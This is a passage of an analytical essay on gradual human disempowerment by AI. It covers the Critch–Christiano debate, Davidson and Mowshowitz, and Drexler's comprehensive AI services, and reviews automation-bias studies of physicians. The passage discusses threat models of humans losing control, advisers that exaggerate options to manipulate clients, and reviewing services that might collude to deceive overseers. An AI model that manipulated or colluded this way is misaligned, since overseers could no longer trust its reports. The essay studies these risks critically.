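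Critch also thought it dangerous to treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A million perfectly aligned steps stay perfect, but if each step is only 0.9999 aligned, the result is $0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000}$, about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, or practically zero. This calculation assumes that small errors multiply and that nobody corrects them. A board that still met its executive once a year would interrupt that process, so the calculation is only as plausible as the story in which boards give up their meetings.

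Christiano still saw it as a central case of misalignment when a system keeps its owner happy with each decision but drifts away from what the owner really wants. Another commenter suggested that the two men had different assumptions about how much work the meeting to realign the executive would involve. If a small team can realign it in a couple of days, a board that skips the meeting has a nearly loyal system and is giving way to competition. If realigning it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, the system was never close to loyal. This seems the best explanation of the disagreement, because it shows that the two men differed over how much work realignment takes and not just over what to call misalignment.

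The two also disagreed about how much a firm would lose by caring for people. Critch expected organisations that want only more resources to outcompete those that also want something else, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano answered that they would win very slowly. He estimated that if owners on average save 99% of their income and one owner saves only 95%, that owner's share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

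The simplest model gives an even smaller fall. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, $s$, and the average owner saves $\bar{s}$, then growth by a factor $G$ multiplies an owner's share by

$$G^{\,s/\bar{s}-1}.$$

With $s = 0.95$, $\bar{s} = 0.99$ and $G = 10{,}000$, this is 0.69, a fall of about a third. So the arithmetic supports Christiano, at least for people who can afford to save nearly everything. A household that spent half its investment income would become about 100 times richer but keep only about 1% of its original share, so it would be very comfortable but disempowered relative to others. The formula doesn't cover people who own nothing at the start.

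Critch's last version of the argument involved rival cultures. Within each country, the organisations keenest on production gain influence, others copy them or invest in them to keep up, and these organisations cooperate with their foreign counterparts better than the countries themselves do. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer would do better to sell its know-how to Chinese rivals at a high price than to give it away, and selling at a high price would also benefit America. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both gained, but firms loyal to their countries would make that deal too.

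They did not settle the matter. Critch never gave an example of perfectly loyal systems leaving their shareholders with nothing. His account of the boards is more persuasive as a description of how owners might knowingly accept less loyal systems in exchange for speed.

### When the measure parts from the aim

Christiano (2019) had already described a slow failure in *What failure looks like*, which begins with the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals that they can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly check the answer.

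Machine learning is largely trial and error on a huge scale, so it should improve the pursuit of measurable goals much faster. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the worry in terms of special-purpose AI, which makes it relevant to an economy of services. No system in the scenario needs a broad plan or an aim of its own.

A police department that wants less crime might track reported crime. Its software could bring that number down by helping officers catch burglars, or by making the report form so long that victims give up. People would soon notice the form and fix it. Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while. Eventually, society becomes too complicated for people to work out the repairs themselves, so people hand that job to systems that also pursue measurable targets. In his scenario, companies come to make much of their profit by manipulating customers and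 capturing regulators, and a country that tries to stop falls behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a time, and thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

Christiano classes this as misalignment, a consequence of failing to solve intent alignment, the problem of building systems that try to do what their users want. That label is clearly right if the police chief wanted safer streets and the software pursued shorter crime reports. But if the chief cares only about the annual figures, the software is doing what he wants, and the conflict is between his aims and the town's. Better training of the software won't fix that, so the town needs an auditor or a different chief.

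Competition comes in later. It explains why a department or a country that has seen the problem carries on anyway. Part I of the essay therefore needs misalignment to get started and competition to keep going, which makes it better evidence for the view in this section than for Critch's. (Part II is about systems that seek influence for themselves, so it concerns agents.)

Institutions pursued bad targets long before machine learning, and the essay offers no measurements to show that the gap between easy and hard goals is widening. Some commenters also doubted that the half-broken world Christiano describes could last, because people with fairly obedient systems would use them to build better ones and undo some of the damage. That argument depends on people still being able to tell whether the new systems are better.

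### Two firms and two obedient programs

Critch's point about boards is easier to judge with invented numbers. Two grain traders, Ashby and Brook, do most of their business with each other. Each earns $10 million a year and employs people to review the orders its software drafts. A firm that drops the review saves $3 million a year, but its unreviewed mistakes spread through the trade between them and cost each firm $2 million. The table gives annual profits in millions, with Ashby's first.

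| | Brook keeps review | Brook drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Ashby keeps review** | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| **Ashby drops review** | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

If Brook keeps its reviewers, Ashby earns 11 million by dropping its own and 10 million by keeping them. If Brook drops its reviewers, Ashby earns 9 million by dropping its own and 8 million by keeping them. Ashby therefore earns a million more by dropping its reviewers whatever Brook does, and Brook faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both drop their reviewers and earn 9 million each, though they would have earned 10 million each if both had kept them.

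With more firms, a wider range of savings creates the problem. Let $b$ be what a firm saves by dropping the review, and $d$ the damage its decision does to each firm, including itself. Each of $n$ firms gains by dropping the review if $b > d$, but all of them doing so leaves every firm worse off if $b < nd$. If $d$ is \$2 million, the problem arises for savings between \$2 million and \$4 million with two firms, and between \$2 million and \$20 million with ten.

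Neither program misbehaves. Ashby's owner asks her program whether to keep the reviewers. It truthfully answers that dropping them pays, and adds that Brook's owner will probably get the same answer and both will end up poorer. She understands this but still tells the program to place orders without review, and it does. The example shows that even when each system obeys its owner, the owners together may not control the result.

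Ashby and Brook could still escape this by signing a contract that fines either firm $2 million for dropping the review. Ashby would then earn $9 million instead of $10 million by dropping it when Brook keeps it, and $7 million instead of $8 million when Brook doesn't. Any fine above $1 million is enough, and the same programs could draft the contract and look for breaches. A law would work too, and would also bind a third trading firm that never signed. In practice, an agreement between competitors to stay slow might break antitrust law. The firms might also disagree about how to share the gains, and each would need a way to check that the other's reviewers are doing real reviews.

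The example also involves only modest losses of money, while Critch's story ends in extinction, and higher stakes may make agreement easier. One participant in the 2021 discussion argued that a handful of powerful states could force a slowdown if truthful AI advisers told their leaders that they would otherwise die. These states already regulate companies for much less serious reasons and have avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century by giving up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. He said both of these personal estimates had fallen over the previous three years.

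Another participant pointed out that an AI adviser can be wrong even when it does what its owners want. Leaders might overrate a military system because it did well elsewhere, and it might then recommend a threat of automatic retaliation that leads to war. So the optimistic argument holds only if aligned systems also forecast well.

### Everyone, or everyone except the owners

Ashby and Brook each lose a million dollars and their reviewers lose their jobs, but the owners are still owners. Tom Davidson's essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) centres on a similar difference. Davidson, who has also studied how AI could enable coups, agrees that replacing workers could concentrate power among a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. He considers this a different danger from an AI-enabled coup, which would concentrate power further and worries him more. But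 he finds little reason to think that all humans would lose power unless the systems were misaligned.

A few dozen people would control the dominant countries and the leading AI companies. Davidson asks why these people would compete so hard, or let their culture drift so far, that they lost their own power, when truthful and highly capable AI assistants could warn them that they were heading for catastrophe.

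Someone with no wage and no bargaining power may see little practical difference between a few owners being in charge and nobody being in charge, but the difference matters a lot for the remedy. If everyone has lost control, the owners also have a reason to support new rules. If the owners have kept control, they may like things as they are, and everyone else needs wider ownership and firm limits on what owners and officials can do. Bales would call the second situation domination if the owners' power is illegitimate.

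Kulveit replied that leaders control their institutions less than Davidson supposes, and that the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't set the taxes or decide how to spend them. Similarly, people might nominally own AI profits while institutions decided how to use them. He also asked whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served a president personally, a republic would have become something like a dictatorship.

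The example of the king is weaker than it looks. English kings lost their power to people who wanted it, not through a series of administrative conveniences. Charles I lost a war with Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs had good reason to give way. This is roughly what the view in this section predicts. Kulveit's question about whom the systems obey is harder to dismiss. Calling a system "aligned" doesn't specify whether it is aligned with a citizen, a minister or a ministry, and a service that a ministry buys will normally follow the ministry's instructions.

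Davidson expects people to have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money now. A defender of Kulveit's position pointed out in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But this restriction applied to AI systems at least as much as to people, so it benefited the investors whom the rules let in. It is evidence of concentration among owners rather than of a loss by humanity as a whole.

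The same defender argued more convincingly that the worry about people who live on state incomes also applies to people who live on investments. If investors have no wage to fall back on, they have more to fear from whoever can change property law.

### Obedient AI for everybody

Davidson's few dozen leaders would matter less if everyone had a capable and loyal system. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this case in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) and still expects people to lose control. He argues that competition pushes companies, governments and individuals to give their AI a goal, such as making as much money as possible, and let it pursue that goal freely. In his view, people could lose control this way even if the systems never disobey, misunderstand their instructions or conspire.

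Mowshowitz was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought AI systems in China and America were unlikely to collude against people and expected lasting checks and balances. Mowshowitz replied that nobody had claimed the systems would collude. He argued that people are the ones who would have to act together, and that competition between AI systems makes this harder.

But he also assumes that many AI systems will become economic actors that no owner really controls, because people will choose to set them up that way. A loan-scoring service is not such an actor. Without the assumption, his argument is close to Ashby and Brook's example, where the owners have handed over a great deal but still own what it produces. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls the process a problem but not really an existential threat by itself.

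Mowshowitz concedes that if people had aligned systems smarter than themselves, asking those systems how to prevent gradual disempowerment could work. He wouldn't want this to be the main plan, because people might take irreversible steps before asking, such as making very powerful models available to everybody.

People would also have to want to know where things were heading. A loyal adviser follows its owner's wishes, which can include not wanting to hear bad news or question a cherished belief. An adviser that overrode such wishes might be wiser, but it would be steering its owner. Defenders of the optimistic view find it implausible that people with honest and capable advisers would never ask, or would ignore the answer.

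One of Kulveit's co-authors, who doubts that even perfectly aligned personal representatives would solve collective problems, was not certain either. This co-author thinks the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier to solve as everyone gets smarter, which nobody has yet been able to test with AI advisers. Better advice would help Ashby and Brook write their contract, but it would also help each of them find loopholes in it.

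## The view that services leave people in charge

Eric Drexler's reply to fears about losing control depends more on how people organise the work than on how loyal each system is. *Reframing Superintelligence* describes comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of services that together could do anything people want from AI, including develop new services, without a single agent running it all. Drexler expects people in such a world to keep making the most important decisions, and his reasons don't assume that anyone is unusually wise.

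Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* came out around the start of 2026 and draws together 27 articles he wrote over two years. It describes intelligence as a resource that people direct at tasks, and claims that AI has been developing much as he described. Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a friendly guide, treats his work as a survey of what people could build, not quite a forecast or a recommendation. On that reading, a company that builds something other than services doesn't prove him wrong. But his work is reassuring only if people keep building services and keep making the big decisions.

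### How services are built, combined and replaced

One of Drexler's examples is engineering design. Applied to a railway bridge, his scheme goes roughly like this:

1. A conversation service talks to the transport ministry and turns its remarks and sketches into a rough concept.
2. A second service turns the concept into formal specifications, going back to the ministry when something is unclear.
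3. Design services propose bridges, simulate them, score them against the specifications and try again.
4. Other services screen the survivors and compare them with rival designs before officials pick one.

Each AI service has a task that ends. When a ministry uses these services to design a bridge, Drexler doesn't think its officials slow the work, because finding out what the ministry wants is part of designing the bridge.

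The design services don't improve themselves either. Separate development services build the next version, using experience from many projects, and engineers can test it before they swap it in. Drexler compares this to self-driving cars, whose manufacturer collects experience from the whole fleet, trains new software centrally and sends it out. So a fleet of $N$ cars gathers a given amount of experience in about $1/N$ of the time one car would need.

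Keeping a system's development separate from its use gives engineers ways to limit it, even if they can't read its inner workings. They can restrict what it learns from, cap its size, or go back to a copy saved before a problem appeared. They would lose most of these options if a service that designs bridges, for example, could rewrite itself while in use.

By 2026 the picture of many specialised systems looked dated in one respect, because a single large model could translate, write code and review designs. Drexler's answer, in a post on the Alignment Forum, is that dividing the labour doesn't require dividing the competence, so one very capable model could fill any or all of the roles. In June 2025 he wrote in *AI Prospects*, his series of essays, that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. The bounds then come from the job people give the model rather than from what it can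 do.

### Why a collection of services need not be an agent

People who worry about a single dominant AI sometimes argue that a large enough set of rational systems would behave as one agent anyway. The argument relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some function $u$, which assigns a number to every outcome.

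Drexler replies that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no second choice to contradict the first. His translator also meets them, because it is a fixed function from one text to another, however much knowledge it contains.

Nor does a group of consistent systems have to be consistent as a group. Suppose three services review an arch bridge, a beam bridge and a cable bridge, and the ministry goes by majority vote. The service that studies cost ranks them arch, beam, cable. The one that studies safety ranks them beam, cable, arch, and the one that studies maintenance ranks them cable, arch, beam. The arch beats the beam by two votes to one, the beam beats the cable by two to one, and the cable beats the arch by two to one. A function that described the group's preferences would need

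$$u(\text{arch}) > u(\text{beam}) > u(\text{cable}) > u(\text{arch}),$$

which is impossible. (This is Condorcet's old voting paradox. Drexler makes the general point without the bridges.) He adds a more practical difference: a client who distrusts one service can go and ask its competitor, which nobody can do with a single agent.

Drexler is right that services need not merge into one mind with one plan. But this helps much less against gradual disempowerment, because it doesn't require such a mind. He accepts that an economy of services would show what he calls tropisms, a word biologists use for a plant's growth towards light. People keep useful software and give it more resources, and competition pushes the technology forward, all without any component wanting this. Drexler says that calling these tendencies a will would be like saying an ecosystem or the world economy has a will, and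 he notes that the world economy already has these tendencies. Critch's production web is a process of this kind.

### How competing services can check one another

Engineers who build something dangerous usually ask for several proposals, send them to independent reviewers and have a team look for flaws in the chosen design. Drexler expects people to do the same with AI services, and he sees no level of AI capability at which this process stops working.

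The usual objection is that very intelligent systems would cooperate to deceive the people using them. Drexler replies that collusion is easiest among a few similar participants who deal with one another repeatedly, see each other's actions and know that they are all in the same position, especially if their scheme can survive a defection. Designers can instead use many reviewers with different training and opposed tasks, any one of which can expose a flaw, and have each make a one-off judgement that the others can't see. A fixed function with no memory can't negotiate. Most of these choices also produce better answers, so engineers would have reason to make them even without considering collusion.

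The weak point is independence, and it matters even when nothing colludes. If each of $n$ reviewing services misses a particular flaw with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, all of them miss it with probability $p^n$. With five reviewers and $p = 0.2$ that is 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is a chance $c$ that the flaw is of a kind that every reviewer is blind to, perhaps because they all learned from the same data. The probability becomes

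$$c + (1-c)\,p^n.$$

With $c = 0.05$ it is about 1 in 20, and a hundred more reviewers would barely improve it. If a ministry has one model propose the bridge and then criticise it under different instructions, five reviewers may give little more protection than one, especially if the second supplier trained its model on much the same material. Drexler's conditions include diversity, but diversity costs money, and a buyer can't easily see whether it is getting any.

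### Tactical and strategic decisions

Drexler accepts that competition will force people to hand over some decisions. People are too slow to steer a missile interceptor or keep up with a trading program, so an army or a bank that relies on them for these tasks may lose. These are tactical decisions, which carry out an aim and often have to be made quickly. He thinks there is much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, which set aims and long-term plans.

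The main argument that services leave people in charge is that strategic decisions can be made slowly. People live with these decisions for years and the stakes are high, so quality matters more than speed. A strategy can still include very fast responses, as long as people plan them in advance. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice.

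Drexler's second reason, probably the most important step in the case, is that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A government can ask it for four energy plans, with the costs and risks of each, and choose among them. He would have the system leave out any plan that another beats on every count, and otherwise let people weigh things that have no common measure, such as cheaper power against a spoiled valley. The government gives up little by choosing, because every plan on the list is good.

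Drexler expects few emergencies so large and sudden that people have to rethink a whole strategy at machine speed, particularly if they have had excellent advice all along. If one comes, a leader can scan the menu of options and choose quickly by instinct. A strategy that people have approved can also leave wide discretion for extraordinary circumstances. People revise long-term plans, so choosing one doesn't bind them for long.

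Finally, senior people like being in charge. Unless they are very confident that a system will choose as they would, the risks grow and the benefits shrink as they hand over higher-level decisions. Drexler expects them to keep their authority until someone removes them by force.

This last reason holds only while leaders doubt the systems, and that doubt could fade. If a finance minister has accepted the first option on the list for ten years and never regretted it, the minister no longer doubts the system, and reading the other three options seems a waste of time. The benefits office in the first example removed its signature for much the same reason.

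The adviser must also describe the options honestly. Drexler addresses this by distinguishing two ways to train an adviser. Let $V(a)$ be the value of the result if the client follows advice $a$, and $P(a)$ the probability that the client follows it. An adviser trained to produce results will maximise $P(a)V(a)$. Suppose a bold pension reform is worth 10 and has a 30% chance of being accepted by a minister, while a timid one is worth 6 and has an 80% chance. This adviser recommends the timid reform, which scores 4.8 against 3. It could score higher still by exaggerating the merits of the bold reform until the minister accepted it. An adviser that maximises $V(a)$ alone recommends the bold reform and gains nothing by exaggerating, because the minister's decision doesn't affect its score.

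This solution suits people who commission an adviser and can specify how developers train it, but most people will buy one ready-made. Drexler concedes that if developers measure success by demand, competition will often favour systems that manipulate people's choices, as he says it already does. The argument also assumes that people really choose among the options an adviser presents, which depends on how they treat machine advice.

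### Drexler's concessions

Drexler's report has a chapter on the "ample risks" of his own model. For example, advanced services would help criminals and hostile states, and could help someone build the dangerous self-directed agent that the model was meant to make unnecessary. Drexler thinks somebody will probably build one unless others prevent it, and he hopes powerful defensive services will be in place by then.

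Other risks can arise without criminals or agentic AI. A service that helps one person may threaten another's job, privacy or business, and both people may have legitimate interests. Drexler leaves such conflicts to politics and law.

He is more worried about services that harm the people who welcome them. In 2019 companies were already using AI to make games more addictive and to make messages appealing, whether or not they were true. He foresees enormous scope for pleasing people while harming them, and suspects that some of the resulting questions may have no good answer. This affects whether people stay in charge, because someone can choose a flattering adviser every morning, with other advisers available, and still be harmed.

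Drexler concedes that services that influence one another could develop unintended behaviour like an agent's. For example, a news site might use one service to write headlines and another to rank stories by clicks. The first learns which headlines get a high rank, and the second learns from readers who see those headlines. Together they may push the site steadily towards outrage, as an agent with that goal would, though neither service's task mentions outrage. Drexler doesn't say how likely such behaviour is, but he asks researchers to study how it might emerge and how to design stable collections of services.

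### Small decisions that add up to a strategy

Separating tactics from strategy means classifying each decision on its own, but some of the most important things that happen to a city come from decisions that are individually small.

A hypothetical bank lends to small businesses in two districts, Northside and Southside. A service estimates how likely each applicant is to repay, and software approves everyone above a cut-off. The board set the lending strategy carefully, spending months on it and asking for several options. The one it chose keeps losses low and doesn't mention districts.

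In the first year, the repayment rate in Northside is one percentage point higher, by luck. Suppose that each point of difference in repayment leads the service to approve two points more of Northside's applications. Loans let shops expand and hire, and their customers then spend more nearby, so suppose also that each point of difference in approvals adds 0.1 points to the next year's difference in repayment. If $g_t$ is the difference in repayment in year $t$, then

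$$g_{t+1} = g_t + 0.1 \times 2g_t = 1.2\,g_t.$$

After ten years, the gap in repayment has grown from 1 point to 6.2, and the gap in approvals from 2 points to 12.4. Northside has new restaurants and a second school, while Southside has empty shops. Each of the many thousands of decisions was reasonable taken alone, and the later ones were more accurate than the first because Southside had by then become a worse risk.

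The outcome in this example depends on its numbers. The gap would shrink if low rents drew enough firms to Southside to close more than 20% of it each year. A rival bank might also notice good businesses there and lend to them, unless its scores came from similar software. Loan officers who followed a common rulebook could produce the same pattern without AI, though their customers might tell them about the empty shops.

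Drexler's framework includes monitoring as a remedy, but somebody has to ask for it. In Drexler's account of a well-run institution, people watch results and revise their plans. A service could map the bank's loans by district in minutes, and once the board saw the map, where to lend would become a strategic decision like any other. The board has little reason to ask for the map, though, because the bank's losses are low. The city council does have a reason, but it doesn't have the loan records and can't change the cut-off. Planners used to argue for years about where a city should grow, whereas here the bank's lending affects that growth before anyone knows there is something to decide.

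Loan decisions aren't urgent in the way missile defense is, since an applicant can wait a week. The bank automated them because it receives thousands of applications and people are expensive. Trelleborg's benefit decisions weren't urgent in Drexler's sense either. Drexler addresses decisions that people delegate for speed or quality, but says little about those they delegate because there are so many. In an ordinary economy, these may be most of the decisions people delegate.

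### Whom the senior decision-makers answer to

If Drexler is right and senior people keep every strategic decision, Davidson's worry about power concentrated in a few of them remains.

Drexler writes that such a person might lose authority if other, more powerful people stop trusting them. Chief executives and generals usually lose power this way, and voters and junior employees play no part in it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* similarly focuses on decision-makers and the people who inform them. In it, Drexler describes good ideas passing from analysts to advisers to decision-makers, and he considers it an advantage that this doesn't require a receptive political environment.

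In the same essay, Drexler praises AI systems for being more stable and steerable than people, who have personal agendas. But an official's personal agenda can include refusing to apply a cruel rule. Drexler also expects AI to break bottlenecks, sometimes by bypassing inflexible organisations. A planning office may look equally inflexible to a developer whether it is slow because it is badly run or because it holds public hearings, but the hearings are part of how residents exert explicit influence.

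He does give a reason why powerful people might share. If AI could make the economy a thousand times larger, they would gain far more from reaching that economy safely than from taking a larger share of it. He assumes that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm. Someone who starts with half the economy and keeps half as it grows a thousandfold gains $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Raising the share from 50% to 90% as well would add only $\ln 1.8 \approx 0.6$, which is too little to justify risking a war.

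This is a serious reason for restraint between great powers, but it is less help to a translator who has lost her wages. Under the same formula, a household whose share of the economy fell by a factor of a thousand would be exactly as well off as before the growth began. If its share fell toward zero, its welfare would fall without limit, because the logarithm has no lower bound. Small gifts from enormously rich people could prevent that, but they would leave the translator dependent on the givers, even if she were perhaps prosperous. Strange Cities lists the concentration of economic power among the topics on which Drexler says little.

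Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, reads Drexler more hopefully. In *Import AI 441*, a January 2026 issue of his newsletter, he calls thinking hard about an AI-filled world and building institutions for it one of the best defences against disempowerment. He adds that the less people build beforehand, the more the character of the AI systems will shape what people consider best. His recommendation implies that services alone won't prevent disempowerment. Ordinary people would need to be able to use some of these institutions against a bank or a ministry, and Drexler's framework permits such institutions without giving anyone a particular reason to create them.

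### The commercial pull towards agents

The services view also depends on customers continuing to buy services rather than agents. Three years before Drexler's report, the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that they wouldn't. A tool that only advises has to wait for a person, so a firm that lets its AI act will operate faster and more cheaply. Branwen also thought agents would become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that can't.

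Drexler answered that buyers want a car driven or a theorem proved and don't care whether an agent does it, so military and economic competition create no special demand for agents. Chai and Railton give a reason to doubt this: solving a problem includes finding the intermediate steps, and a user may be unable to list these in advance, particularly when the outcome of one step determines the next. Customers mostly need help when they can't specify every step, so they want a system that can find the steps itself, and that ability makes a system more of an agent.

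Adding agency to a capable service may not be hard. Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) mostly accepts a commenter's suggestion that intelligence is difficult to achieve, while adding agency is more like writing a good prompt. This supports Drexler's claim that intelligence doesn't require agency. It also means that technical difficulty won't stop anyone with a capable service from quickly turning it into an agent.

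Clark, an early user of the agents that laboratories now sell, set several research agents to work from a coffee shop and went for a hike. By the time he finished, he says, they had read thousands of papers and written reports that would each have taken him a week. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, then built a search system for his newsletter archive in under an hour, including downloading the software and making an interface. He had been trying to do this with Claude for several years, but it could previously do the steps only one by one. This time it chained them together while he checked in occasionally. He says his colleagues are also working out how to manage fleets of agents.

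*Among the Agents* (2026), written by a user for the American think tank FAI, lists a similar month's work, including creating, sending and tracking invoices, collecting and analysing every proposed state law about AI, and building a model to predict corn yields. Both users are enthusiasts who picked their own successes, and one works for a seller. Their accounts are good evidence of what the products could do by January 2026, but they are a poor guide to what a typical firm had handed over.

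Branwen was evidently right that people would want agents. Drexler replies that "agentic" workflows still organise behaviour around tasks and don't involve a system pursuing its own goals. He had earlier contrasted, on the Alignment Forum, an agent, whose open-ended goals may give it reason to seek power, with an "agency", in which each task has limits on time and budget. A large organisation can do ambitious work this way. The people who sent spacecraft to the Moon did so even though none of them understood the whole project.

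This view is fair for much of what Clark and the FAI writer describe. The work of producing a research report ends, and a person reads the result. The FAI writer also says that the automatic analysis does not replace reading a bill he intends to write about, which is the division of labour that Drexler predicted.

But limiting an agent's time and money doesn't limit the effects of its actions. An agent given one hour and fifty dollars to chase unpaid invoices can still lose the firm its oldest customer. People can check a translation before they use it, but the agent's actions have already taken effect by the time anyone reads the log.

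Even short, well-defined tasks can form a series with no end if no person has to approve the next one. This could happen with Clark's next plan, which was to build "lieutenant agents" that would hand out work while he slept. He expects to be surrounded before long by systems that work from an ever more general impression of his goals. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, shows how loosely agents' activity can be tied to a task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, reports tens of thousands of agents interacting there, with posts about security holes in agent software, cryptocurrency scams and how to swap one underlying model for another. Such a forum also meets two of the conditions that Drexler said make collusion easier, since its members interact repeatedly and can see what the others do, although their large number makes collusion harder.

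In *AI Prospects*, Drexler accepts that competition constrains people's choices in the near term. But he says little about when people would want agents even with services available, another gap that Strange Cities points out. On the LessWrong copy of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a commenter who had joined the original discussion of comprehensive AI services complained that Drexler ignored such questions when others raised them.

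Drexler's definition makes it harder to settle whether products sold as agents contradict his model. Comprehensive services include the service of coordinating other services behind one interface, and he says the result could behave as people once imagined an obedient general agent would. A product therefore can't count against the model just because its maker calls it an agent. His safety argument is easier to challenge because it depends on the services actually being bounded. It applies to an invoicing agent that drafts awkward letters for the bookkeeper to send and stops at the end of the month until she restarts it. It applies much less to one that sends the letters, restarts itself and reports to another agent.

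## Whether choosing among machine-made options is still control

Drexler's argument that AI services leave people in charge depends on people really choosing among the options the services offer. Suppose a council wants to redesign its bus network. A planning service generates 1,000 possible timetables and presents only three, with their costs and journey times. The council debates them for a month and votes for one. Legally the council has made the decision, but it never saw the other 997 timetables and might have preferred one of them.

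### Four powers in one vote

"Deciding" covers at least four powers here, and the council can lose some of them while keeping others:

- *Setting the aim.* Someone has to say whether the network should cut the cost per passenger or, for example, get every pensioner to a clinic within an hour.
- *Drawing up the options.* The service does this when it generates the timetables and picks three.
- *Choosing among them.* The council does this when it votes.
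- *Rejecting them all.* The council can send back all three, or keep the old network.

Choosing among the options is more visible than setting the aim or rejecting the whole list, but it may matter less. If the council sets the aim and can reject every timetable, it could pick at random among three good ones without losing much. But if the aim came from the supplier's default settings and the council must approve a timetable by a deadline to keep its grant, even a month of debate over the three would give it very little control.

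### How much of the narrowing the service does

One rough way to measure the service's part is to count halvings. Getting from 1,000 timetables to one takes about ten successive halvings, because $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. They divide like this:

$$\log_2 1000 = \log_2\frac{1000}{3} + \log_2 3 \approx 8.4 + 1.6.$$

The service does 8.4 halvings and the council 1.6, or 16% of the total.

This figure understates the council's role if the council also sets the criteria. Suppose it ruled beforehand that no village may lose its last bus, and 900 of the 1,000 timetables break that rule. The service applies the rule, but the council's judgement accounts for the 3.3 halvings from 1,000 to 100. Adding the vote brings the council's share to 4.9 halvings, nearly half the total. The power to demand a new list has a similar effect. A council that sends back nine lists and then chooses from all ten has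 seen 30 timetables, and choosing one of 30 is also 4.9 halvings. The council may not have to use this power, because a supplier that expects a refusal has reason to keep unpopular timetables off the list.

The measure can also overstate the council's control. If all three timetables close the same depot, the vote cannot affect whether it closes. And if councillors pick the timetable at the top of the list 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, their vote contributes only about 0.6 bits of information on average.

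Even that doesn't prove they are deferring, because the service may have learned their taste and put their likely favourite first. Counting halvings therefore can't show whether a council is deferring or getting what it wants. That requires seeing what people do when the recommended option is wrong, which researchers have tested mostly on doctors.

### What reviewers do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.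 This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

However, both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. It doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone, and some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from the errors.

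In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having physicians answer each question alone first. The 46 physicians, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, could then change their answer after seeing one from CORA, a system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

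The best test of control is the 48 decisions in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 64.6%. When they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and supportive citations weren't assigned at random. A physician who was already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in a citation. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that references make machine advice safe to approve.

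The participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) were closer to the council's position, because they saw a model's top two candidate answers. The analysis covers 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing the two candidates raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the model got right, and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on the 76 it got wrong.

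Other studies seem to show much less deference, partly because they measure harm per decision rather than per wrong recommendation. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI output harmed pathologists' answers in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model's prediction was wrong in only 120 observations, so the rate among wrong predictions was about one in ten. Similarly, the 23 answers that physicians made worse in Chanda and colleagues' study were only 3% of all their decisions. The rate per decision is more useful to a hospital estimating how much harm to expect, while the rate per wrong recommendation is better evidence of whether the doctor is still deciding.

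In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments.

### People who refuse too much

People often do not accept good advice from machines, so they are not simply deferring to them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians did not adopt CORA's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases (36%) in which their own was wrong. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one at almost exactly the same rate.

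Judges also override software often. Some American courts give them a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence, along with a recommendation about release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes one study in which judges followed such recommendations 70% of the time and several others that found frequent overrides.

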